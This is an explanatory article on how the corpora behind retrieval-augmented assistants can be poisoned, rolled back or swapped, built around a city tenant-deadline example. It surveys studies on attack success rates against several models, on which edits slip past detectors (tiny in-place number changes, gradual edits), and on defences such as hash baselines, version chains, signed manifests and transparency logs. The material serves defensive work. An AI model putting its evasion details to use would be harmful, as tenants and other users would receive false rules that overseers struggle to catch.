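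The products chosen for editing had ranked tenth of ten. After the edit, an average of 80% of the edited descriptions were still among the ten candidates. The share was 87 to 98% for fluent edits written with the help of a language model. When a fixed block of instructions was pasted into every description, it was 50% with one retriever and 68% with another. Edits made of optimised strings of characters almost never led to a recommendation. The most effective fluent edits put the product among the assistant's three recommendations about 54% of the time.

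These survival rates probably understate how often a change like the city's would survive. A document in tenth place drops out if its score falls even slightly, and when Yin and colleagues edited products that started in sixth place, 88.5% stayed in. The city's deadline page starts in first place and changes by one digit. A reranker scores a passage on whether it answers the question, and "60 days" answers it as directly as "30 days". This is an inference, because neither Nie's group nor Yin's tested such a small factual change, but none of the reasons they give for failed attacks applies to it. An official page with one wrong number lacks the awkward wording that gets an added text filtered out.

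Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on examples from 104 queries, and it found nearly all the edited descriptions. In a realistic mix, where about one document in ten was edited, about 29% of the documents it flagged were unedited. Off-the-shelf detectors missed all or nearly all of the most effective edits. All of these tools look for signs of inserted instructions or promotional text, which a changed deadline doesn't contain.

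Duplication gives the city some protection. If three other documents still have the 30-day figure and the retriever returns one of them, the model has conflicting evidence, and a careful answer would mention the conflict. Someone who edits the documents one at a time wears down that protection, and the assistant may give mixed answers for weeks before it consistently gives the wrong one.

### Do newer models resist?

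Older experiments differ on how readily models follow false evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept to their trained answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent counter-evidence, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. An edit that leaves the rest of an official page intact should be closer to the fluent counter-evidence than to the name swaps.

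Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five ways of writing a single false document on eight models, using 300 questions that the systems had previously answered correctly. On GPT-5.5, a document that simply stated the false answer succeeded for 30 to 46% of questions, depending on the question set, while one that presented it as an update succeeded for 69 to 91%. Documents written to inject the false answer directly succeeded for 91 to 99% of questions on the older GPT-5.2 but only 53 to 57% on GPT-5.5. The vulnerability to false updates is awkward to fix because a system that looks things up is supposed to accept updates.

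Of these, the plain statement is the most similar to a changed deadline. The true passages stayed in the corpus during the test, so an in-place edit that removes the only true passage might succeed more often than 30 to 46% of the time. But the study counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the response, even if the response rejected it, which raises the rates.

Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. On GPT-4o, one version of CorruptRAG succeeded 85 to 89% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 36 to 57% in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests. Both groups used the same retriever, gave the model five passages and drew 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, so differences in prompts, question samples or scoring must account for much of the gap. A single figure such as "90% success" is therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would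 succeed against the city's assistant.

Some defences worked well on some models. One is to ask the model to weigh the passages against its own knowledge before answering. This cut the attacks' success rate to between 4 and 12% on GPT-5.2, but left it between 31 and 77% on the smaller GPT-5-mini. The researchers didn't test it on GPT-5.5. The defence also depends on what the model already knows, and it probably doesn't know a local deadline.

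### Genuine documents that are out of date

Genuine but outdated documents also mislead models, which matters if somebody restores last year's index. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (*Stale-Document Poisoning*, 2026) collected 317 cases of changed official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They asked models about the current guidance, kept the questions each model answered correctly without help, and asked those again with one outdated item in the prompt. Without the item, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly. Adding it overturned 74 of the model's 83 correct medical answers.

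Four open models, told to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, showed large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Correct answers overturned, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 66–91% |
| Law | 20–62% |
| Platform policy | 41–54% |
| Software | 17–35% |

Much of the effect comes from instructing the model to follow the document. On medical questions with a neutral prompt, the outdated document overturned 37% of correct answers from a small Qwen model and 30% from a small Llama model. With the instruction, the figures were 75% and 66%. Many organisations give their assistants a similar instruction to keep them from answering from memory. Open models also followed the up-to-date medical document when Ahmed and colleagues supplied it instead, giving the current answer almost every time.

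Showing the models the date of the question hardly helped. In another test, the researchers kept the old document the same and moved only the question's date, from before the guidance changed to after. The two largest open models switched to the new answer in 6 and 7 of 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50 cases. A page in last year's index would not normally include that end date, because its writer did not know a later rule would replace it, so the system would have to get the date from somewhere else.

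These tests gave the model one short statement and no current document, so they resemble a full rollback more than a single old leaflet among newer pages. Ahmed and colleagues used an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and the rates may not apply to later models.

### Do readers check the citations?

If the model accepts the false deadline, the tenant could still catch the error by opening the cited page. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust by showing people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

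The effect of adding citations is the firmer finding because the researchers controlled how many citations people saw. Readers chose whether to check them, and those who did may have been more doubtful to begin with. Reporting trust in an answer also differs from acting on it, for example by waiting until day 40 to report a pay rise.

Whether opening the source exposes a change depends on which copy somebody altered. If they altered only the chunk in the index, as with McKinsey's Lilli, the source exposes the change because the city's page still says 30 days. If the page itself says 60, the link leads to an official web address that agrees with the assistant. Ding and colleagues compared relevant citations with random ones, and anyone who reads a random citation can see that it is unrelated. A careful tenant who opens the altered page would probably become more confident in the wrong deadline.

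## How do version histories and diffs reveal a changed corpus?

A tenant who opens the altered page has no older copy to compare it with, but the city can have one if somebody saved it where the person who changed the page couldn't access it.

The city first approves a version of the corpus and copies it, with a hash of every item, to storage that the assistant's editors and administrators can read but not change. A scheduled program then hashes every item in the live system and compares the results with the stored hashes. For each difference, it looks for a change record that gives a reason, an approver and the hash of the approved new text. A person examines every difference that has no such record. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of the research organisation's guide to AI security, lists hashing and digital signatures among the ways to validate a document, but this is general advice without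 test results.

The change record needs the hash because nobody will read 1,000 to 1,500 changed documents after each update. The program can use the hash to set aside every document that matches its approved text. If the record only named the page ("housing page updated"), a later, unapproved edit to the same page would also match it.

Each approved update becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, which helps an attacker who makes changes gradually. If the attacker alters one document a month, each monthly comparison shows only one difference, and a tired reviewer may approve it. If the city also keeps last year's baseline, a comparison against it will show all twelve edits together.

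Comparing file hashes can spread an edit instead of stopping it. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, runs an AI help desk for the scientists who submit data. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software compares file hashes with a stored manifest. If it finds any difference, it rebuilds the whole index and replaces the live one in a single step. This keeps answers current, but the software doesn't check whether anyone approved the change, so a false edit to a source file would also go live.

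### Protecting the history itself

Someone with enough access could alter the history along with the documents. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, propose a document store that links the versions of each document in a chain. The hash of version i covers its content, author, time and number, as well as the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(contentᵢ, authorᵢ, timeᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing version 3 therefore breaks the chain from version 3 onwards. Backdating an edit or putting a colleague's name on it has the same effect. However, computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who can rewrite the whole history can also recompute every later link. Only someone who had saved the latest hash elsewhere before the tampering would then notice.

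That copy can be very small. *Distributed Security* (2026) describes the Merkle tree, which hashes each item, then hashes those hashes together, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. A change to any item changes the root. For the city's 10,000 documents, hashed in pairs, 14 further hashes are enough to prove that a given page belongs to the collection with that root. The city could publish the 32-byte root every month, and any outsider could later use it to check whether a page matches that month's version.

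### What Git, data-versioning tools and snapshots record

Many organisations already keep some form of version history. Git is the standard version-control program for source code. DVC extends version control to large data files, and lakeFS extends it to whole data stores.

| Tool | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Every committed version of a text file, with a name, a date and a message | Proof of who made the change, unless the person signs it, and a readable diff of binary files such as an index |
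| DVC | The hash of each data file, which Git then tracks, with the data stored separately | The changed sentence, unless someone compares the two stored copies |
| lakeFS | Commits and branches for a data store, with lists of added, changed and removed objects | The meaning of a change inside an object |
| Database snapshot | The complete contents at one moment | Who changed what, why, and anything that someone changed and reversed between two snapshots |
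| Plain vector index | The current chunks and vectors | All earlier versions |

With weekly snapshots, someone could add the 60-day rule to the database on Tuesday and remove it on Friday without leaving any difference between the snapshots taken before and after. The database's log might still show both commands.

Sulpovar and colleagues note that Git, DVC and lakeFS keep versions of files but don't track whether a document has been approved, as their own system does. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote themselves, and the history includes the approval. That mode is optional, and by default the system approves each new document on creation. They concede that the system can't stop a reviewer from approving misinformation.

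They also point out that an ordinary index keeps no numbered versions, so the operator has to restore a backup to recover last month's state. Vendors can add snapshots, but search works without them, so an operator has to choose to set them up. In Prajapati's LiveVectorLake test, the median search took 65 milliseconds on the current version and 1.2 seconds on past versions, which is slow for a chatbot but fast enough for an investigation.

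### The same edit at seven levels

Suppose the city has its baseline and somebody changes the figure on the source page from 30 to 60 days. The edit then passes through every level of the system, and the city can make a different comparison at each one.

| Level | What to compare | What the diff shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file | The live page with the approved page | One line, with 60 in place of 30 | Changes made after collection |
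| Extracted text | The stored text with a fresh conversion of the approved page | The same line, plus any text that readers of the page can't see | Changes to the chunks |
| Chunk record | The stored chunks with chunks cut from the approved text | One or two changed chunks | Vectors that don't match their text |
| Embedding | The stored vector with one computed from the approved text | A small shift in one or two vectors | What changed, and whether it is important |
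| Retrieval settings | The live settings with the approved ones | Nothing, because this edit left them alone | Every change to a document |
| Retrieved passages | The results for the same question, before and after | The same identifiers, but a new hash for one passage | Passages that no test question retrieves |
| Final answer | The answers to the same question, before and after | "60 days" in place of "30 days" | Questions that nobody asked, and the cause |

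Comparing versions at any stage from the source file to the embedding catches edits made at that stage or earlier, but misses later ones. Comparing passages and answers can catch an edit made at any stage, but only for the questions somebody asks, and it produces many false alarms.

At the chunk level, a harmless edit can look larger than a harmful one. Changing "30" to "60" leaves the chunk boundaries in place because the length stays the same, while an extra sentence at the top of a long page can shift all the later boundaries and change dozens of hashes. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoids this by first comparing the old and new versions, then replacing only the chunks that overlap the changed characters. In a synthetic test, this cut the work of re-embedding after a one-word edit by 77%. It would also give a reviewer fewer changed chunks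 to check.

Overlapping chunks can expose tampering. The Protein Data Bank's help desk uses chunks of up to 2,000 characters that share 400 characters with adjacent chunks, so one sentence may appear in two records. An intruder who edits the sentence in only one record leaves a contradiction in the database.

The city can recompute an embedding from the approved text and expect it to match the stored vector exactly if the model and number format are the same. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, computed embeddings of the same texts five times with three models and got identical vectors every time, as long as the number format stayed the same. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed the vectors slightly.

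Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that comparing stored vectors with recomputed ones doesn't work for the compressed formats that many live databases use. They propose recomputing the compressed codes and checking those instead, when a document enters the index, when one site copies from another, and in periodic audits. In their samples, this check didn't reject any genuine vectors. It doesn't cover the links between vectors that some indexes use to speed up searches, because the text alone doesn't determine those links.

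Settings belong in the baseline too. They are usually a short text file, so any change is easy to read. When Kim and colleagues changed only the number of retrieved passages, from one to three, the system responded wrongly in 2.1 to 9.3% of their tests, depending on the dataset.

### Separating a real change from noise

A retrieval diff has to allow for ordinary updates. Wang and Tallent added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and repeated 100 searches. On average, about 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, but the rest stayed in exactly the same order. New documents push old ones off the list without changing how similar the old ones are to the question. If two old documents swap places, something else has changed, such as a text, vector or setting. Changing the embedding model hides this signal, because two models shared only 43 to 54% of their top 50 results.

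Researchers disagree about how consistent search results are when nothing has changed. Wang and Tallent rebuilt several kinds of index five times and got identical results from all of them. Sulpovar and colleagues repeated 50 searches on 1,060 synthetic documents, and a common type of approximate index returned varying documents for 80% of the searches. The results may differ because Wang and Tallent fixed the random seeds, while Sulpovar and colleagues used settings that they describe as realistic for live systems. The city would have to measure how much its own system's results vary before it could interpret a retrieval diff.

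An outside auditor also needs to know that the results came from the approved version. *V3DB* (2026) presents a vector database that can, on request, produce a cryptographic proof that a search ran against a particular committed snapshot, and checking the proof takes milliseconds.

Answers vary even more than search results. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, put 400 questions to a system before and after enlarging its index of web pages, and asked each question twice in each state. Even with the index unchanged, the two answers differed in wording 74.75% of the time and in meaning 10.9% of the time. Between the two states, they differed 81.2% and 21.1% of the time. Ning takes the difference as the effect of the update:

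excess change = disagreement between versions − disagreement within a version

That leaves 6.4 percentage points for wording and 10.25 for meaning. If the city asked each question once and compared the wording, the update would not have caused most of the differences the city found.

Average accuracy is also a poor signal that a corpus has changed. In Ning's test, it fell by only 1.5 points even though 40 of the 400 questions switched from one repeated answer to another, because some answers became right while others became wrong. One wrong deadline among thousands of correct answers would change the average even less.

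### RAGShield and the edit it missed

These methods all compare a document with its own earlier version. Many defences instead judge a document by its source and by how well it fits with other documents. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) combined both checks in a defence for government assistants and tested it against in-place edits.

Every document in RAGShield carries a signed attestation:

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

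Here h is the hash of the text after the software strips out hidden characters, s the source, τ a trust score, k the fingerprint of the signing key, t the time, and σ a signature over h, s and t. The system rejects new documents with missing or forged signatures. It also blocks a document if removing hidden content shortens it by more than 20%. Trust scores run from 1.0 for laws and regulations to 0.1 for unsigned material, and the retriever multiplies each passage's similarity by its trust score.

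A signature can't stop an employee who holds a valid key, so RAGShield also compares each new document's embedding with those already in the corpus. Its contradiction check flags a document whose similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, which suggests the same subject but a different text. Two more checks flag documents that have too few close neighbours or lie far from their topic's average, on the assumption that a real policy change normally appears in several documents at once.

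Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions, with six kinds of adversary. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which an attack succeeded. Patil didn't run a deployed language model from end to end, so success probably means that false text reached the retrieved passages, not that a model gave a false answer.

| Adversary | False documents | No defence | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
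|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who adds unsigned documents | 15 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider who forges signatures | 10 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who adds validly signed documents | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Someone who hides text inside ordinary files | 8 | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who knows the defence and adds fake supporting documents | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents in place | 20 | – | – | 17.5% |

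In the attack in the last row, the insider changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, for example from 1788 to 1789. RAGShield detected none of the edits. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time (95% interval 12.9 to 23.4%), a higher rate than any of the other attacks achieved with no defence.

The content checks examine only new documents and use the existing corpus as their reference, so they never ran on the edited passages. Running them would probably not have helped, because the mean similarity between the old and new passages was 0.9964, far above the 0.92 at which the contradiction check stops treating two texts as different. An edited official page would also keep the original's high trust score.

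A byte comparison detects changes of any size, because altering even one digit changes the passage's hash. It also flags harmless edits, such as a corrected comma, so each difference needs a recorded reason.

Comparing each vector with its own predecessor would probably have worked too. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.9964 corresponds to a distance of

√(2 × (1 − 0.9964)) ≈ 0.085

The largest shift Wang and Tallent measured from changing the number format was about 0.006. The edit moved the vectors more than ten times as far, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

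Patil recommends hash pinning, which means storing each document's hash at deployment and treating any later mismatch as a change that needs a new attestation. The paper lists this part as designed but not built, and its tests used simulated signatures. A hash would catch the edits, but a test could have shown how many legitimate changes staff would have to explain each week.

The zeros in the table need some caution because the corpus is tiny, at 500 passages, and with 200 questions the true rates could be as high as 1.9%. Patil also compared RAGShield with two rival defences but wrote simplified versions of both. The simplified RobustRAG let through at most 0.5% of attacks, so the test gives little reason to prefer RAGShield against these five attacks.

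Patil credits the content checks with catching small numerical changes, such as a tax deduction of $15,500 instead of $15,000. That explanation is doubtful because a changed number barely moved the embedding in the in-place test. RAGShield used MiniLM-L6, which picked the answer with the right number only 50.6% of the time in the main test by Deng and colleagues. The checks more likely reacted to a new document on a subject the corpus already covered. A genuine leaflet about an old rule could also trigger them, so the reported 0% false-alarm rate may not hold in a regularly updated corpus.

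The content checks also depend on a clean starting point. When Patil put false documents into the corpus before switching RAGShield on, attacks still failed with 2% of the corpus poisoned, but 5.7% succeeded at 5% and 12.9% at 10 to 20%. A hash baseline depends even more on a clean start. If the page already says 60 days when the city takes its first hashes, the false rule will match the baseline every night, and correcting it will set off the alarm.

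### Using a model to describe the changes

A diff of 10,000 documents can be too long to read, so a reader might have a language model summarise it. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) built a system, *VersionRAG*, that does this for software manuals. It compares consecutive versions line by line, asks a language model to describe each difference, and stores the descriptions for users to search.

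The test of VersionRAG used 100 questions about 34 documents. Ten concerned changes that no changelog mentioned, such as the disappearance of a function from the manual. VersionRAG answered six of the ten correctly. An ordinary RAG system answered none, and GraphRAG, which stores facts as a network of linked entities, answered one. Ordinary retrieval can find passages from both versions, but neither passage mentions the change.

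The 60% result comes from a sample of only ten, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83%. The result also depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-R1 70B reached 60%, GPT-4o Mini 40% and Llama 3 8B only 10%. Llama also produced 42% fewer descriptions of changes from the same documents. Huwiler and colleagues warn that the system may miss small edits with large consequences, such as a new default value that weakens security. A new deadline is also a small edit that can have large consequences.

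Language models are also inconsistent at judging whether two texts mean the same thing. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) tested them on pairs of nearly identical documents with one altered meaning, and found that their scores varied with position and document length. An ordinary program can list every changed number in deadlines, amounts and dates without having to judge meaning. A model's summary can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but the raw diff should stay available.

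### Testing with fixed questions

File comparisons show what changed in the document store, but not how the system will answer tenants. To check the answers, the city can keep a fixed set of questions with approved answers and ask the questions again after every update, which programmers call regression testing. *RAGOps* (2025) recommends running such tests whenever the data or the software changes, first on single modules, then on retrieval, and finally on the whole system.

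Approved answers go out of date when the rules change. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the answers before and after a known change to the corpus. The answer should stay the same if only the layout changed, but it should reflect any change to a fact. They made 28,500 controlled changes across five datasets, and the average violation rate for each dataset and type of change was between 4.9 and 10.2%.

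The method identified wrong answers with F1 scores from 0.927 to 1.000. F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The best of four standard quality scores reached 0.570. The perfect results came from financial questions with a single number as the answer. For those questions, the method and the marking scheme are effectively the same check, so 0.927 is more informative.

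Faithfulness, one of those standard scores, measures how much of an answer the retrieved passages support. If the assistant repeats a false 60-day deadline from a retrieved passage, its answer is perfectly faithful. It would also pass Kim and colleagues' test, because the answer changed when the text changed. To detect the false deadline, the city has to combine the test with its change records. If nobody approved a change to the rule, the answer should still be 30 days.

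The larger problem is that the test may never ask about the deadline. If an edit affects a share p of all the questions that people ask, then n randomly drawn test questions all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one question in 1,000 depends on the reporting deadline. A test of 500 questions then has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing an edit to that deadline, and reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 3,000 questions. If an edit affects 1% of questions, a 500-question test will miss it less than 1% of the time. This kind of test is therefore much better at detecting a wholesale swap than a single false number.

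Repeating the test with the same questions doesn't improve these odds. If the set has no question about the deadline, repeating it won't detect a change to the deadline, and an insider who has seen the questions can avoid the topics they cover. Six fresh sets of 500 would lower the chance of a miss to about 5%. The city would have no approved answers to fresh questions, but it could ask both the live system and a stored copy of the approved one and compare their answers.

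The formula also assumes that the city can recognise a wrong answer. At the rate Ning measured with an unchanged index, about 54 of 500 repeated questions would get an answer with a different meaning. A true alarm would be hard to distinguish from those 54 unless the city asked each question several times.

Random questions are therefore an inefficient way to look for a single edit. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) measures how well a set of test questions covers the documents and identifies the gaps. The city could start with the rules that cost people money when the assistant gets them wrong, and write a question for each deadline and amount. It could also write a question for every passage that the hash comparison shows has changed. One question about the reporting deadline is more likely to reveal the altered rule than 500 random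 ones, provided the approved answer on file is still 30 days.

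## How can a system tell whether a new index is the right one?

Comparing documents with an approved version works well when few of them should have changed. But nearly everything in a whole new index may differ for good reasons, and the city has to decide whether to use the index at all.

### Switching from the old index to the new one

If the city's own staff build the new index beside the old one, they have time to check it. Weaviate advises measuring search accuracy with the new embeddings before the switch. Qdrant's *Blue-Green Cluster Deployment* recommends building the new index on separate servers when an organisation regularly replaces its whole dataset, because a bad upload then can't affect the live service.

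The switch can go wrong even if the new index is sound. In Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, one request can remove the alias from the old index and add it to the new one. According to Elastic's *Aliases*, the addition can still take effect if the removal fails, unless the administrator has set an option that makes the whole request fail. An alias can point to several indexes, so if the city's command names the wrong old index, the assistant could search last year's rules and this year's together.

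An alias can also include a filter that limits which documents a search can find. A date filter could hide the 30-day rule without changing the index or the alias's name. After a switch, the city should therefore read back the alias's full definition and compare it with the approved one.

Some switches don't involve the alias. In a method Qdrant describes, each record holds two vectors, one from the old embedding model and one from the new, and a setting in the application's query selects which to search. The evidence of that switch is in the application's code or configuration.

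None of these commands tests whether the new index is the approved one. The city needs a program that checks the index and moves the alias only if the checks succeed. A device that installs a knowledge pack needs the same kind of program.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature remains mathematically correct after the signed files go out of date, so last year's pack still passes the signature and hash checks.

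Software updates have the same problem. The Update Framework, a design for secure update systems, deals with several attacks that need no forged files. The Update Framework's *Security* defines a rollback attack as supplying files older than those the device has already received. In a freeze attack, the device keeps receiving files it already has, so it never detects newer ones. A mix-and-match attack combines files that never existed together, such as this month's documents with last month's index.

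### The checks, in order

Suppose the city's assistant uses housing pack 41 from a national publisher, and pack 42 arrives.

The manifest names the signing key, and the device first searches for that key in its trust store, the list of keys it recognises. It then checks whether the publisher has revoked the key, for instance because somebody may have stolen it. If the key is still valid, the device uses it to verify the signature on the manifest.

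Next, the device hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. A single manifest that covers both the documents and the index also prevents mix-and-match attacks, in which an attacker combines, for example, an old index with new documents. Separate signatures on each file wouldn't prevent this, because the old index and the new documents would each have a valid signature.

The sequence number shows whether the pack is newer than the installed one. The rule is

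s_new > s_installed

so the device accepts 42 and rejects 40. It also rejects another copy of 41, which prevents a replay, meaning the repeated delivery of a version it already has. An honest return to old content then requires the publisher to issue it again under a higher number.

The expiry date limits how long anyone can rely on a pack. If packs expire after 30 days, somebody who withholds updates can keep the city on an old version for at most 30 days before the device detects that it has expired. This only works if the device checks the expiry date of the pack it is using, as well as the dates of new packs.

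The last things to check are the embedding model and the settings. The earlier example gave the tenant's question the vector (3, 4, 0). Suppose the publisher embedded the documents with a different model that produces the same numbers in reverse order. The deadline chunk's vector becomes (1, 2, 2) instead of (2, 2, 1), and its similarity to the question falls from 0.933 to 0.733. The parking chunk's vector becomes (4, 3, 0), and its similarity rises from 0.480 to 0.960. The assistant now ranks the chunk about parking permits first, although every document is correct. Real models differ in more complicated ways, but if their vectors have the same number of values, the search can run without an error message.

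Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend that the manifest also record how the publisher chunked the text and built the index, where the documents came from, and what data the publisher used to set any similarity threshold. Some assistants decline to answer if the best chunk's similarity is below this threshold, and a value that suits one index may be wrong for another. The verifier they tested checked only the embedding model.

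### Nine invalid packs on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reported testing two verifiers on nine invalid packs, using a Raspberry Pi 5 without a network connection. The original pack contained 950 passages from Wikipedia articles. The simpler verifier accepted a signature from any key in the trust store and then checked the file hashes. The layered verifier also checked for revoked keys and checked the sequence number, expiry and embedding model.

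| Pack offered to the device | Signature and hashes | Layered checks | Why the layered verifier rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | The key is not in the trust store |
| One passage modified | Rejected | Rejected | The documents' hash doesn't match |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | The index's hash doesn't match |
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected | The sequence number is too low |
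| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | The sequence number is not higher |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected | The expiry date has passed |
| Built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | The device uses a different model |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | The publisher has revoked the key |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected | The signature doesn't match the named key |

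Both verifiers accepted a valid newer pack. The simpler one took a median of 4.53 milliseconds to check it and the layered one 4.55. The extra checks added almost no time because they compare a few short values, while most of the time is spent reading and hashing files. Checking would take longer for a larger pack, or if the device had to read the files from its storage card first. In the test, they were already in memory. Loading the pack and the embedding model took about 2.7 seconds, so even a much slower check would hardly delay an update.

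The score of three against nine partly reflects how the researchers built the simpler verifier. Its trust store still contained the revoked key, and the verifier had no way to reject that key, so it had to accept both packs signed with it. The researchers also chose the nine packs themselves, and their company sells software in this area. But they have released their code and data, and the results for old, repeated and expired packs follow directly from what a signature covers.

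Both verifiers also accepted a correctly signed pack with false passages, because none of the checks concerns whether the text is true.

### The flaw in the first verifier

The last row of the table is there because the first version of the layered verifier accepted that pack. That version checked whether any trusted key matched the signature and, separately, whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the manifest, so the two checks could examine different keys. A pack signed with the old, revoked key passed the first check because that key was still in the trust store, and it passed the second if its manifest named the current key.

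Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake during their own review. The corrected version tries only the key named in the manifest, so both checks apply to the same key. They added the case to their tests and reran them all.

Such mistakes also occur in specialised security software. The vulnerability database Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in the Go-language version of The Update Framework. The software didn't check correctly for rollbacks, so an attacker could make devices install older releases. The city should therefore test its verifier with packs it ought to reject, since even a faulty verifier accepts a good pack.

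### What the tests took for granted

The tests assumed that an attacker can't reset the stored sequence number. If somebody restores the city's device from an old backup where the number was 30, pack 31 looks new again.

They also assumed that the device loads exactly the files it checked. Loading takes hundreds of times as long as checking, so a program that checks the files and then opens them again leaves time for someone to replace them. The same problem can arise with an alias if someone changes the new index after the checks but before the switch.

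The tests didn't cover a power cut during an update, which could cause trouble without any attacker. If the power fails after the device starts using pack 42 but before it saves the new number, the device runs 42 while its records still show 41. The tests also didn't cover updates to the trust store, which need their own protection because anyone who can add a key to it can sign packs that the device will accept. They assumed that the device keeps a separate number for each type of pack, so that parking pack 90 doesn't block housing pack 42.

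The expiry check depends on the device's clock. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that without a reliable clock, sequence numbers still keep old packs out but can't show that someone is withholding new ones. For simplicity, they created the signing key on the device. In real use the publisher would keep it elsewhere, since an intruder who found it could sign any pack.

Sequence numbers also create a risk that the nine packs didn't include, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker with a stolen key issues a pack with a very high sequence number, and the device then rejects every genuine update as too old. To recover, someone has to lower the stored number, which the device is supposed to prevent.

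### Four documents and one root hash

A device can't detect from its own pack that the publisher's key has been stolen or that the publisher is sending different packs to different cities. It needs a public record of what the publisher released, and the root hash of a Merkle tree is short enough to serve as one.

An example collection has four documents: the deadline rule (hash 12), the reporting form (45), the parking rules (7) and a leaflet (60). A toy rule combines two hashes by adding three times the first to seven times the second and keeping the last two digits. Real systems use a secure hash function, but the structure is the same.

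| Step | Deadline rule gives 30 days | Deadline rule gives 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the deadline rule | 12 | 58 |
| Combined with the form (45) | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so 51 | 3 × 58 + 7 × 45 = 489, so 89 |
| Parking rules (7) and leaflet (60) combined | 3 × 7 + 7 × 60 = 441, so 41 | 41 |
| Root | 3 × 51 + 7 × 41 = 440, so 40 | 3 × 89 + 7 × 41 = 554, so 54 |

An adviser who has a copy of the deadline rule and the published root, 40, can check that the copy matches the root without seeing the other documents. The adviser hashes the rule, gets 12, and needs only two more numbers from the city, 45 and 41. Combining 12 with 45 gives 51, and combining 51 with 41 gives 40. A copy that says 60 days produces 54. With a secure hash function, nobody could in practice find replacements for 45 and 41 that make the altered rule produce the published root.

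A published root is useful only if everyone sees the same one. A transparency log is a public list designed so that its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them unnoticed. Web browsers rely on such logs to check website certificates. The log is itself a Merkle tree, with one entry for each release. Let R₁ to R₄ be the roots of four monthly releases, H the hash function, and L₂ and L₄ the log's own root after two and four months:

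L₂ = H(R₁, R₂)

L₄ = H(L₂, H(R₃, R₄))

An auditor who saved L₂ in the second month needs only H(R₃, R₄) to confirm that the log still starts with the same two releases. If the operator has changed R₁ since then, hashing the saved L₂ with H(R₃, R₄) will not give L₄.

A device with a connection could read the log and see that release 42 exists even if someone keeps sending it release 41. If devices refuse packs whose roots aren't in the log, an attacker with a stolen key would have to log the root of a fake pack too. The real publisher could then notice an entry it didn't make, but only if someone checks the log. Auditors also have to compare the log roots they received, because a dishonest operator could show different lists to different people.

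### Proving which index answered a question

A published root identifies the approved index, but a tenant can't tell whether the server searched it. An operator could publish the root of this year's index and keep using last year's. For collections that the owner wants to keep private, such as patent or legal databases, *V3DB* addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it.

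Before answering any questions, the operator sorts the vectors into lists of similar ones and pads each list to the same length, because the proof needs a calculation of fixed size. It then publishes a commitment, com, which consists of a Merkle root for the lists and a hash of the tables used to compress the vectors. For each question, the server compares the question's vector, q, with the centre of every list, searches the nearest lists, and returns the k best results. If the user disputes them, the server produces a proof π, and anyone can run

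Verify(com, q, results, π)

An output of 1 means that the specified search on the committed index gives exactly these results, and 0 means that the check failed.

Sorting is expensive to prove step by step. In V3DB, the server supplies the sorted list and proves two simpler facts about it: the list has the same entries as before, and none of the remaining entries is closer to the question than the chosen ones. To compare the entries, the proof system picks a random number α and checks

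(α − x₁)(α − x₂)…(α − xₙ) = (α − y₁)(α − y₂)…(α − yₙ)

where the x values are the original entries and the y values the sorted ones. For the entries 8, 3 and 5 and α = 10, the left side is 2 × 7 × 5 = 70. The sorted list 3, 5, 8 gives 7 × 5 × 2, also 70. If someone replaces the 3 with a 4, the result is 60. A false list could match by luck, but this is extremely unlikely when α comes from a very large range. In the largest comparison, this method cut the time for one proof from 527 seconds to 24.

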